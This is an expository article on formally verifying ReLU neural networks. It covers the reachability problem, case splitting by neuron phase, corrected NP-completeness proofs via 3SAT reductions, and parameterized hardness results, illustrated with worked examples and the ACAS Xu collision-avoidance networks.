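# Formal verification of feedforward neural networks: SMT solving, abstract interpretation and the reachability problem

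## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Formally verifying a neural network means using a computer to prove mathematically that the network's outputs have a stated property for every input in a given set. A program called a verifier takes the network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. It either proves that no allowed input leads to a forbidden output or finds an allowed input that does.

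Formal methods of this kind come from software engineering, where they check programs that people have written. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that a neural network also follows a precise sequence of instructions. But a training procedure chose the network's numbers by adjusting them until it did well on a collection of examples, and a person reading those numbers can learn almost nothing about how the network will behave on other inputs. This matters most where safety depends on the network. In an early case, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of a set of networks designed to steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions.

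The two main families of verification methods start from the same mathematical question. Satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solving splits the question into cases and settles each one by logic and arithmetic. Abstract interpretation computes an outer bound on everything the network can output.

### The network

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction, without loops. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds a constant to each sum, which together make an affine map. It then applies a fixed activation function to every result. The most common choice in verification research is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Layer k therefore computes

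h_k = ReLU(W_k · h_(k−1) + b_k)

where h_(k−1) is the list of numbers from the layer before (h_0 is the input x), W_k is a table of weights and b_k a list of constants called biases. One sum together with its ReLU is a neuron. The last layer usually leaves the ReLU out, so that outputs can be negative. Training has already fixed all the weights and biases by the time verification begins, so the whole network is an ordinary function N from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. Verifiers mostly treat it as a function on exact real numbers, although the computer that runs it will round.

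A very small network can serve as an example throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

- z1 = x1 + x2, and h1 = ReLU(z1)
- z2 = x1 − x2, and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = h1 + h2

For the input (0.5, −0.2), z1 is 0.3 and z2 is 0.7, so y is 1. For (−0.5, 0.8), z1 is 0.3 and z2 is −1.3, which the ReLU turns into 0, so y is 0.3. The property to prove is that y stays below 2.5 for every allowed input.

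### The reachability problem

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) states the question in its standard form, the reachability problem. Given a network N, a list of linear inequalities on its inputs and another on its outputs, the problem is to decide whether some input x satisfies all the input inequalities while its output N(x) satisfies all the output inequalities. A linear inequality compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant, as in x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 3.

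A safety property sounds like a different sort of claim, because it speaks of all inputs and the reachability problem asks for one. Negation connects them. Write X for the set of allowed inputs and U for the unsafe set, the outputs that the property forbids. The property is

for every x in X, N(x) is not in U

and it fails exactly when

there is an x in X such that N(x) is in U.

The second statement is a reachability problem with U as the output set, so the property holds if and only if the answer is no. An x that makes the answer yes is a counterexample. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) state the same condition in terms of the reachable set, which is the set of all outputs N(x) for x in X. The property holds if and only if the reachable set lies inside the set of acceptable outputs.

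Verifiers report results using terms from logic. SAT ("satisfiable") means that a counterexample exists, so the property fails, and UNSAT ("unsatisfiable") means that none exists, so the property holds. Newcomers often reverse the two because SAT is the undesired result.

In the example, X is the square of points with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and U is the set of outputs with y ≥ 2.5.

### Solving the example by hand

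If the network had no ReLUs, y would be an affine function of the inputs and the question would be a linear program. Linear programming is the task of deciding whether a list of linear inequalities has a common solution, and of finding a solution that maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of the variables. Some algorithms do this in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

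A ReLU is not linear, but it is made of two linear pieces. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call the piece a ReLU is on its phase. In the active phase, the input z is at least 0 and the output is z. In the inactive phase, z is at most 0 and the output is 0. At z = 0 both phases apply and give the same output. Once we fix the phase of every neuron, the network is affine again, and the conditions for those phases, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, are linear inequalities that we add to the list. Each combination of phases gives one linear program.

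Two neurons make four combinations, each of which covers a quarter of the input square:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Where in the square | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≥ −x2 | 2·x1 | 0 to 2 |
| active | inactive | x2 ≥ x1 and x2 ≥ −x1 | x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 |
| inactive | active | x2 ≤ x1 and x2 ≤ −x1 | x1 − x2 | 0 to 2 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≤ −x2 | 0 | 0 |

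We now add the unsafe condition y ≥ 2.5 to each row. With both neurons active, a counterexample would need 2·x1 ≥ 2.5, so x1 ≥ 1.25, but x1 is at most 1. With only neuron 1 active, it would need x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5, but x1 and x2 are each at most 1, so their sum is at most 2. With only neuron 2 active, it would need x1 − x2 ≥ 2.5, which is impossible for the same reason, since −x2 is also at most 1. With both neurons inactive, the output is 0, which is less than 2.5. None of the four linear programs has a solution, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds.

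The exact range of the output is [0, 2]. No row of the table goes above 2 or below 0, and the inputs (x1, 0) with x1 running from 0 to 1 produce every value in between. If the property were that y stays below 1.5, the input (1, 0) from the first row would be a counterexample, because it gives y = 2.

### Two properties of real networks

What to prove is less obvious for a network that does something useful. We would like to prove that an image classifier labels every picture of a dog as a dog, but nobody can write a formula that specifies which images show dogs. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write one would probably not need the network. Researchers instead prove narrower properties that they can state exactly.

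The most studied of these is local robustness: the classifier's answer stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of one example. A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest. Take an example x0 that the network puts in class c, and a distance ε. The input set X contains every x with

x0_i − ε ≤ x_i ≤ x0_i + ε for every coordinate i

which is the L-infinity distance, the largest change in any single coordinate. For an image, every pixel may shift by up to ε, all at the same time and in different directions. The network is locally robust at x0 if, for every x in X, output c is larger than every other output.

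The unsafe set is then a union, because a counterexample exists if any other class scores at least as high as class c. A classifier of ten digits therefore gives nine reachability problems, each with one linear output inequality, and robustness requires UNSAT on all nine. Papers differ on whether a tie counts as a failure. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts it as one, since it requires a margin strictly above zero. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) assigns a tie to the class with the smallest index, so that every input has exactly one class.

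Robustness depends heavily on the input and the distance ε. Katz and colleagues checked one of the aircraft networks around five arbitrary inputs. At one, they found a counterexample for ε = 0.05 and proved robustness for ε = 0.025. At three others, the network's advice stayed the same even for ε = 0.1.

For a controller, the properties to verify can be more specific to the task. The aircraft networks are a prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for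 "clear of conflict", which means carry on, and for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score, the reverse of the classifier's convention.

One of the rules that Katz and colleagues formalised says that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Its input set is

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
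- direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
- intruder's heading at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own (exactly opposite is about 3.14)
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, intruder's at least 960

At those speeds the horizontal gap closes in under a second. The unsafe set contains the outputs where the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four scores. These outputs satisfy four linear inequalities at once, so each network needs only one reachability problem. The rule applies to 42 of the 45 networks, all except the three for which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds of vertical separation remain.

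Both properties can be written as linear inequalities on a single network's inputs and linear inequalities on its outputs. Richer properties, such as fairness or the behaviour of a controller over time, need more expressive specification languages.

### Proof, testing and attack

Developers already test networks on many inputs. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues object that such testing cannot rule out faulty behaviour in a network, because its inputs are continuous and infinitely many points lie between those tested.

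Testing can easily miss a violation, even in the small network. Suppose the property were that y stays below 1.999. This is false, but only about one allowed input in 4,000 violates it, so a thousand inputs drawn at random would all pass about 78% of the time. Even a small image has hundreds of input values, and the violating region can then be a far smaller share of the input space.

An adversarial attack is a more directed search. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes which small change to the input would bring the output closest to a violation, steps in that direction, moves the input back into the allowed set if it has left, and repeats. This works well from most starting points in the example. But in the quarter of the square where both neurons are inactive, y is 0 everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot move. Restarting from another random point usually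 fixes this, but the problem is harder to detect in larger networks.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes a counterexample that an attack missed. The network had been robustly trained, and the input was a handwritten "eight" with ε = 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found only images that the network still classified as an "eight". A complete solver then found an image within the same distance that the network classified as a "two". This image was in a corner of the allowed box, and over much of the box the gradient did not point toward that corner.

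Zhou and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They trained 26 networks to be wrong at chosen points and right almost everywhere around them, then discarded the points that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 known counterexamples. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. Tjeng and colleagues list several defences that looked successful until someone designed a new attack. A successful attack does prove that the network is unsafe, and attacks take little compute, so many verifiers run one first and start on a proof only if it finds nothing.

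### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Soundness alone is easy, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. The methods that Liu and colleagues survey are all sound by design, but some give up completeness for speed. These methods compute a larger set that contains the true reachable set. If that larger set overlaps the unsafe set, either the network violates the property or the approximation is too loose, and the method cannot determine which.

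The guarantee of completeness also assumes unlimited time. Tjeng and colleagues observe that under a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of its queries, though it will resolve more with a longer limit.

Papers use the term "complete" differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a complete verifier as one that confirms every true property. An attack that reports "the property holds" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete by this definition, because a true property has no counterexamples. It also confirms some false properties, so it is not sound.

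Of the two definite answers, SAT is easier to check, because anyone can confirm it by running the network once on the counterexample. UNSAT is a claim about infinitely many inputs, and there is no comparably simple way to confirm it.

### The number of cases

The method used in the hand calculation above is sound and complete for any ReLU network. It lists the combinations of phases, solves a linear program for each, and returns UNSAT if none has a solution. But each added ReLU can double the number of combinations, so n ReLUs allow up to 2^n. One ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Katz and colleagues found that solvers splitting the problem this way could handle only very small networks. The reachability problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

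Often many of the combinations never arise. If a verifier can compute bounds on z that lie on one side of 0, that neuron has the same phase for every allowed input and needs no case split. A neuron whose bounds allow both phases is unstable. In the example, z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable and all four cases need checking. If the input set is smaller, with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, then z1 and z2 both lie between 0.25 and 1.25. Both neurons are then always active, y equals 2·x1 throughout, and the verifier has to solve only one linear program.

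## Why is exact verification NP-complete?

Splitting the reachability problem by phases can take up to 2^n linear programs for a network with n ReLUs. A better algorithm might avoid most of that work, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time on every network. Because the problem is NP-complete, such an algorithm would also give fast solutions to many other problems that people have studied for decades. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 to have proved NP-completeness, but both halves of their proof contained a mistake. Sälzer and Lange corrected both in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

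### NP, reductions and 3SAT

Complexity theory classifies yes/no problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the instance. An instance of reachability consists of a network and the inequalities on its inputs and outputs. Its size is the number of bits needed to write down all the weights, biases and constants, which must be rational so that this number is finite.

The class P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as linear programming. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is extra information of polynomial length that an algorithm can use to confirm the answer in polynomial time. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an imaginary machine that guesses the certificate and then checks it.

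A standard example is 3SAT, a problem about variables that are either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is three literals joined by "or", and a formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use this formula, with four variables and three clauses:

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

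Setting X1 and X2 to true and the other two variables to false satisfies the formula. That assignment is a certificate, and anyone can check it by reading through the clauses once. Finding one is harder in general, because n variables have 2^n assignments. This formula has only 16, and 10 of them satisfy it.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every question of type A into a question of type B with the same answer. If B has a fast algorithm, so does A, because we can translate the question and run the algorithm for B. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Since 3SAT is NP-complete, a reduction from 3SAT is enough to show that another problem is NP-hard.

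If any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, all of them do, and P equals NP. Most complexity theorists expect that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns circuits built from additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this problem had been considered a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

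### Why the problem is in NP

The obvious certificate for reachability is a counterexample, which Katz and colleagues used in their proof. They guess an input x, run the network on it, and check the inequalities, all in time polynomial in the sizes of the network and x.

The certificate x may be too long to check in polynomial time. Inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and even a fraction might need exponentially many. Reading such a certificate would take exponential time. The proof must therefore show that whenever a counterexample exists, a short one exists too. Katz and colleagues did not show this, even in their extended 2021 version, as Sälzer and Lange point out.

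Sälzer and Lange guess the phases instead. For a network with n ReLUs, the guess is n bits, one per ReLU. They then check the guess by solving the linear program for that combination of phases, as in the hand calculation.

Any solution to the linear program is an input that puts each neuron in its guessed phase and satisfies all the inequalities, so it is a counterexample. Conversely, every counterexample puts each neuron in some phase, and guessing those phases gives a linear program with a solution. So the answer to the reachability problem is yes if and only if some guess gives a linear program with a solution.

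Take the small network from the first section with the false property that y stays below 1.5. The guess "active, active" gives

x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, 2·x1 ≥ 1.5, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1

and (1, 0) is a solution. The guess "inactive, inactive" forces y to be 0, so its linear program has no solution. That failure is harmless, because a "yes" requires only one good guess.

This repairs the proof because the certificate no longer contains any real numbers; the linear programming algorithm finds them in polynomial time. The argument also supplies the step that Katz and colleagues left out: if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. So if a counterexample exists, at least one is short enough to guess, and the original certificate works after all. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses this approach in a recent proof, guessing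 a rational input of polynomial length.

Mixed-integer linear programming, where some variables must be whole numbers, is also in NP. Translating reachability into it would be a quicker way to prove that reachability is in NP, but the usual translation needs a finite bound on the value entering each ReLU. Sälzer and Lange note that such bounds exist in general only if the input set is bounded, which the reachability problem does not require.

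The proof also extends to unsafe sets that are unions, such as the one for a classifier of the digits 0 to 9. The certificate then also includes which of the nine incorrect classes scores at least as high as the correct one.

The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2^k combinations of phases, so an algorithm can try them all instead of guessing. If k is fixed at 10, it solves at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs and affine neurons the network has. Reachability is therefore in P for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. Stable neurons do not count towards k because their phase is already known.

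### From a formula to a network

To prove NP-hardness, we must translate formulas into networks. Given any 3SAT formula, we build a network, an input set and an output set such that the network maps some input in the input set into the output set exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast verifier could therefore be used to solve 3SAT quickly.

Katz and colleagues assembled the network from small parts called gadgets. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose for the moment that inputs can take only these two values. Three gadgets are then enough:

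- not: 1 − x
- or: 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), where q1, q2 and q3 are the values of a clause's literals
- and: the sum of the outputs of all the "or" gadgets

If all three literals are 0, the "or" gadget outputs 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU's input is 0 or negative, so the gadget outputs 1. The ReLU is needed because a plain sum q1 + q2 + q3 could be as large as 3, and a clause with three true literals could make up for two clauses with none. Since each gadget outputs 0 or 1, the final sum is the number of satisfied clauses, and a formula with m clauses is satisfiable if and only if some input of zeros and ones gives the sum m.

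But the inputs of a network are real numbers, and no list of linear inequalities can restrict them to 0 and 1. If two points satisfy such a list, every point on the line between them does too, so a list that allows 0 and 1 also allows 0.5. Fractional inputs would break the reduction. For example, three variables can form eight different clauses, one for each pattern of negations. No assignment satisfies all eight, because each assignment makes exactly one of them false. But if all three inputs are 0.5, every literal equals 0.5, every clause adds up to 1.5, and every "or" gadget outputs 1, so the sum is 8, as it would be if the formula were satisfiable.

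The network therefore needs another gadget to exclude fractional inputs. Katz and colleagues chose a very small number ε and, for each input x between 0 and 1, computed

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, which holds for every x from 0 to 1, not only for x within ε of 0 or of 1 as they claimed. With ε = 0.1, for example, the input 0.5 gives ReLU(−0.4) + ReLU(−0.4) = 0, which is allowed. The largest value on this range is ε, at x = 0 and x = 1, so the requirement excludes nothing between 0 and 1, and the input (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is still accepted.

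Sälzer and Lange replaced this gadget with

bool(x) = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

and required the result to be exactly 0. At most one of the two ReLUs is positive at a time, and together they give the distance from x to 1/2. That distance equals 1/2 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the requirement allows exactly these two values, even if x can be any real number. Katz and colleagues fixed the same error in a slightly different way in their 2021 version.

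Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska published a proof with a similar problem in 2018, a year after Katz and colleagues published theirs. It uses the sign of a number to represent a truth value, but the signs of two numbers do not always determine the sign of their sum. For example, 2 + (−3) is negative, while 2 + (−1) is positive.

### One hidden layer is enough

The network described so far has several layers and a separate output for each "bool" gadget. Sälzer and Lange also gave a version with a single hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the hidden layer contains

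- two neurons for each variable, ReLU(1/2 − x_i) and ReLU(x_i − 1/2), which enter the output with weight 1
- one neuron for each clause, ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which enters with weight −1

Each literal q is x_i if the variable is not negated and 1 − x_i if it is. Both expressions are affine, so a clause neuron can compute with them directly, without a separate "not" gadget. The network has 2n + m ReLUs. Each input lies between 0 and 1, and the target is y = n/2.

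The example formula has 4 variables and 3 clauses, which makes 11 ReLUs and a target of 2:

| Part of the formula | Hidden neurons | Weight in y |
|---|---|---|
| X0, X1, X2, X3 | ReLU(1/2 − x_i) and ReLU(x_i − 1/2) for each of the four | 1 |
| X0 or X1 or X2 | ReLU(1 − x0 − x1 − x2) | −1 |
| not X0 or X1 or not X2 | ReLU(x0 − x1 + x2 − 1) | −1 |
| not X1 or X2 or X3 | ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3) | −1 |

Four inputs show how it behaves:

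| Input (x0, x1, x2, x3) | Sum of variable neurons | Clause neurons | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (0.2, 1, 1, 0) | 1.8 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The input (0, 1, 1, 0), the satisfying assignment from above, reaches the target. When all four variables are false, the first clause fails and its neuron subtracts 1. The two fractional inputs fall short of the target even though none of their clause neurons subtracts anything.

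This works for every formula. The two neurons for a variable add up to the distance between x_i and 1/2, which is at most 1/2 and reaches 1/2 only when x_i is 0 or 1. The variable neurons therefore contribute at most n/2. The clause neurons can only lower y, because a ReLU is never negative and its weight here is −1. So y reaches n/2 exactly when every x_i is 0 or 1 and every clause neuron is 0. At an input of zeros and ones, a clause neuron is 0 exactly when its clause has a true literal. The inputs that reach the target are therefore exactly the satisfying assignments.

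Since y never exceeds n/2, the target y = n/2 is equivalent to y ≥ n/2. The problem is then an ordinary safety question, like those in the first section, about whether y stays below n/2 for every input in a box. The formula is satisfiable if and only if this property fails.

Bounding the maximum of y from above with an error below 1 is also NP-hard. Suppose that the formula is unsatisfiable and that the three literals of each clause use different variables. Take any input in the box and round every coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1. Some clause is false at the rounded point. If rounding moved its three variables by d1, d2 and d3, then at the original input the variable neurons contribute at most n/2 − (d1 + d2 + d3) to y, and the clause neuron subtracts at least 1 − (d1 + d2 + d3). So y is at most n/2 − 1 everywhere in the box. The maximum is therefore n/2 if the formula is satisfiable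 and at most n/2 − 1 if it isn't, so an algorithm that computed such a bound would solve 3SAT.

### Sparse connections and few weights

The problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and Sälzer and Lange show that it also remains NP-hard if each ReLU has only one input with a nonzero weight. In their construction, hidden neurons without a ReLU add up the literals of each clause, and the output inequalities require every sum to be at least 1. The ReLUs are needed only to force the inputs to 0 or 1.

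If every hidden neuron must have a ReLU, the problem is NP-hard with at most two nonzero inputs per neuron. The "or" gadget then becomes a chain:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − x3))

The innermost ReLU is 1 only if x1 and x2 are both 0. The middle one is 1 only if x3 is also 0, and the outermost one turns that 1 into a 0. In every other case the chain outputs 1.

One could also object that these networks rely on a few convenient numbers, such as −1, 1/2 and 1, which training is unlikely to produce in just this combination. Sälzer and Lange answer this with a construction whose weights and biases all come from the set {−c, 0, d}, where c and d can be any positive fractions. It has eight layers and gives each variable two inputs, one for the variable and one for its negation. The truth values are no longer 0 and 1. True becomes 1/c and false becomes −d/c², because these are the only two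 points where

d − c·ReLU(−c·x) − c·ReLU(d·x)

equals 0. With c = d = 1, this expression is 1 minus the absolute value of x, and the truth values are 1 and −1. If c equals d, even the weight 0 is unnecessary, provided that the input inequalities may link several variables.

### Short counterexamples and long proofs

The definition of NP requires a short certificate only for "yes" answers. For reachability, a counterexample is the certificate for "yes" (SAT). A "no" answer (UNSAT) proves the property, but membership in NP does not guarantee a short certificate for it.

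The class coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has a short certificate. Deciding whether a property holds for every allowed input is in this class, since a counterexample certifies a "no". Bollig shows that deciding such claims is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in coNP.

No known form of proof is both short for every true property and checkable in polynomial time. Finding one would show that NP and coNP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. Splitting on the neurons' phases does give a proof, but its length grows with the number of cases, which can reach 2^n for n neurons. Many true properties have short proofs, for example where only a few neurons are unstable.

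### What the result leaves open about trained networks

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases in an infinite family of networks of growing size, so it does not determine how long any particular network takes to verify. The 45 ACAS Xu networks are a fixed collection, and only experiments can show how hard they are. If P and NP differ, the result rules out a verifier that always runs in polynomial time, but it does not mean that a verifier must go through all 2^n combinations, even in the worst case.

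The networks in the proof are also constructed to encode formulas rather than trained, though the SAT ReLU benchmark for verifiers does use this kind of reduction. Katz and colleagues expected poor performance in the worst case but wrote that performance in practice "can be quite reasonable", as it often is for solvers of 3SAT and similar problems. In their experiments, the solver could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which shrank the search space by a factor of ten or more.

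Sälzer and Lange consider it unlikely that anyone will find a useful class of networks and properties for which reachability is in P, because practical networks easily meet the conditions under which the problem is NP-hard. Their theorems support this for classes defined by structure, such as the number of layers, the connections or the set of weights. But verification can be NP-hard for a class even if most networks in it are easy to verify. A trained network with one hidden layer belongs to the same class as the networks built from 3SAT formulas, but that alone does not make it hard to verify.

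Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian which suggests that slightly changing the weights of a hard network does not make it easy to verify. Soltanalian adds independent random noise to every weight and bias and proves that the expected speed of any sound and complete verifier is still limited. This does not settle how hard trained networks are to verify, because adding random noise to weights is different from training them.

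The result implies that, unless P equals NP, every sound verifier must sometimes take longer than polynomial time or leave a true property unproved. A sound verifier that always finished in polynomial time and proved every true property would, when run on the 3SAT networks, report a proof exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. It would therefore decide 3SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. SMT solvers can take a long time, while abstract interpretation is fast but leaves some true properties unproved.

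## What makes the problem easier or harder?

Reachability can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is fixed. In 2021, Sälzer and Lange left open whether fixing something else, such as the number of inputs, would have the same effect. Fixing both the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers does, but fixing only one of them is not enough unless P equals NP.

### Few inputs and few layers

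Take a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons. Each neuron changes phase where its weighted sum is 0. This is a line if d is 2, a plane if d is 3, and a hyperplane in general. The hyperplanes cut the input space into regions. Inside a region every neuron keeps its phase, so the network is affine there. With n hyperplanes in d dimensions, the number of regions is at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + ... + C(n, d)

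where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The small network has two lines in the plane, which gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, one for each case in the hand calculation. A hundred neurons on two inputs give at most 5,051 regions, although they have about 10^30 combinations of phases. No input produces the other combinations.

For fixed d, this sum grows like n^d. A second layer divides the regions further. Suppose we add a second-layer neuron ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) to the small network. Where both first-layer neurons are active, h1 + h2 equals 2·x1, so the new neuron changes phase along the line x1 = 0.5. Where only neuron 1 is active, it changes phase along x1 + x2 = 1, and where only neuron 2 is active, along x1 − x2 = 1. Where both are inactive, its weighted sum is always −1, so it never changes phase. Three of the four regions therefore split in two, giving seven regions.

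Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe an algorithm that starts with the whole input space as one region and goes through the hidden layers in order. At each layer, it cuts every existing region along that layer's hyperplanes and uses a linear program to discard pieces that have no interior. With input dimension d and n neurons per layer, each region yields on the order of n^d pieces, so L hidden layers give on the order of n^(L·d) regions. The algorithm then solves the reachability problem with one linear program per region. If L and d are both fixed, the exponent is constant and the running time is polynomial.

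Polynomial time can still be far too long. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, so the exponent is 5 × 6 = 30, and 50^30 is about 10^51. That is far fewer than the 2 × 10^90 combinations of phases, but still too many for any computer to check.

### Fixing only one of them

The problem is NP-hard even with a fixed number of layers if the number of inputs can grow, because the 3SAT reduction uses a network with one hidden layer.

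The problem is also NP-hard when the number of inputs is fixed but the number of layers is not, even with a single input. Froese and colleagues prove this by encoding many choices as the digits of one number. For example, the input 527 stands for the choices 5, 2 and 7. Two ReLUs can form a step that is 0 up to just below a threshold and 1 from the threshold on. With thresholds at 100, 200 and so on up to 900, five of the nine steps equal 1 at 527, so their sum is the first digit. The next layer subtracts 500 and finds the second digit in the same way. Once the network has all the digits, its remaining layers evaluate a logical formula on them. The output is positive for some input exactly when the formula has a solution.

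NP-hardness does not determine how fast the running time must grow with the number of inputs, d. For a network of size N = 1,000 with d = 10, an algorithm that takes 2^d·N steps needs about a million, while one that takes N^d steps needs 10^30. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d)·N^c, where f can be any function but c is a constant. Such an algorithm could be practical for networks with few inputs.

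Froese and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, reachability is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. Their proof uses the W-hierarchy, the classes W[1], W[2] and so on, whose hardest problems are probably not fixed-parameter tractable. A typical W[1]-hard problem is clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k nodes that are all connected to each other. Trying every set of k nodes out of n takes about n^k steps, and every known algorithm has an exponent that grows with k. Any W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as clique in this sense. Higher classes correspond to logical circuits with more successive levels of many-input gates. Reachability with L hidden layers is W[L]-hard in the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues write this as W[ℓ−1] for ℓ layers because they also count the output layer.

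For one hidden layer, they start from a version of clique in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each. The network has k inputs, one per colour, however large the graph is:

- Each node gets a whole number, chosen so that different pairs of nodes always have different sums. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 have this property.
- For each colour, three ReLUs per node form a spike. Its height is 1 where the input equals the node's number, and it falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8.
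- For each pair of colours, three ReLUs per edge form a spike where the sum of the two inputs equals the sum of the edge's two nodes.
- The output is the sum of all the spikes.

Suppose nodes 1 and 2 are red, 4 and 8 are green, and 13 and 21 are blue. The input (2, 8, 13) picks one node of each colour, which contributes 3 to the output. The pairs of these nodes have the sums 10, 15 and 21, and each pair joined by an edge contributes 1. The output is therefore 6 if the three nodes form a clique. If the graph has no clique with one node of each colour, then at every input, including fractional ones, at least one colour or pair of colours contributes 0, and the output never exceeds 5. A verifier that decides whether the output can exceed 5 also decides whether the graph has such a clique.

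The same construction limits how far any algorithm can improve on listing the regions. The exponential time hypothesis is the widely used assumption that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If it is true, then for a fixed number of layers, the exponent on N must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, as it does when we list the regions.

Extra depth can also make a simple property hard to verify. Deciding whether a network ever outputs anything other than 0 takes polynomial time with one hidden layer but is NP-hard with two.

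### Zonotopes and approximate answers

For networks with one hidden layer and no biases, verification is equivalent to an old geometry problem about zonotopes. The zonotope generated by vectors a1 to an is the set of all sums t1·a1 + ... + tn·an in which every t lies between 0 and 1. Some verifiers also use zonotopes as an abstract domain.

ReLU(w·x) is the largest value of p·x for any point p on the line segment from 0 to w. A sum of ReLUs is therefore the largest value of p·x over a zonotope, which is the sum of their segments. Let Z+ be the zonotope of the neurons with positive output weights, and Z− that of the neurons with negative output weights. The output is positive for some input exactly when Z+ is not contained in Z−.

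In the small network, both neurons have positive weight, and Z+ is the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). If we subtract 2·ReLU(x1) from the output, Z− is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), which does not contain the corner (1, 1). The input (0, 1) confirms this, since the output there is 1. Deciding whether one zonotope contains another is therefore also hard, and Froese and colleagues show that it too is not fixed-parameter tractable in the dimension under standard assumptions.

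An approximate answer is no easier to compute in the worst case. Bounding the maximum output with an additive error below 1 is NP-hard, as the 3SAT network showed. Froese and colleagues show that approximating the true maximum to within a multiplicative factor is also NP-hard for every factor, however large. Their networks have a positive maximum if the encoded problem has a solution and a maximum of at most 0 if it does not, so an approximation within any factor would distinguish the two cases.

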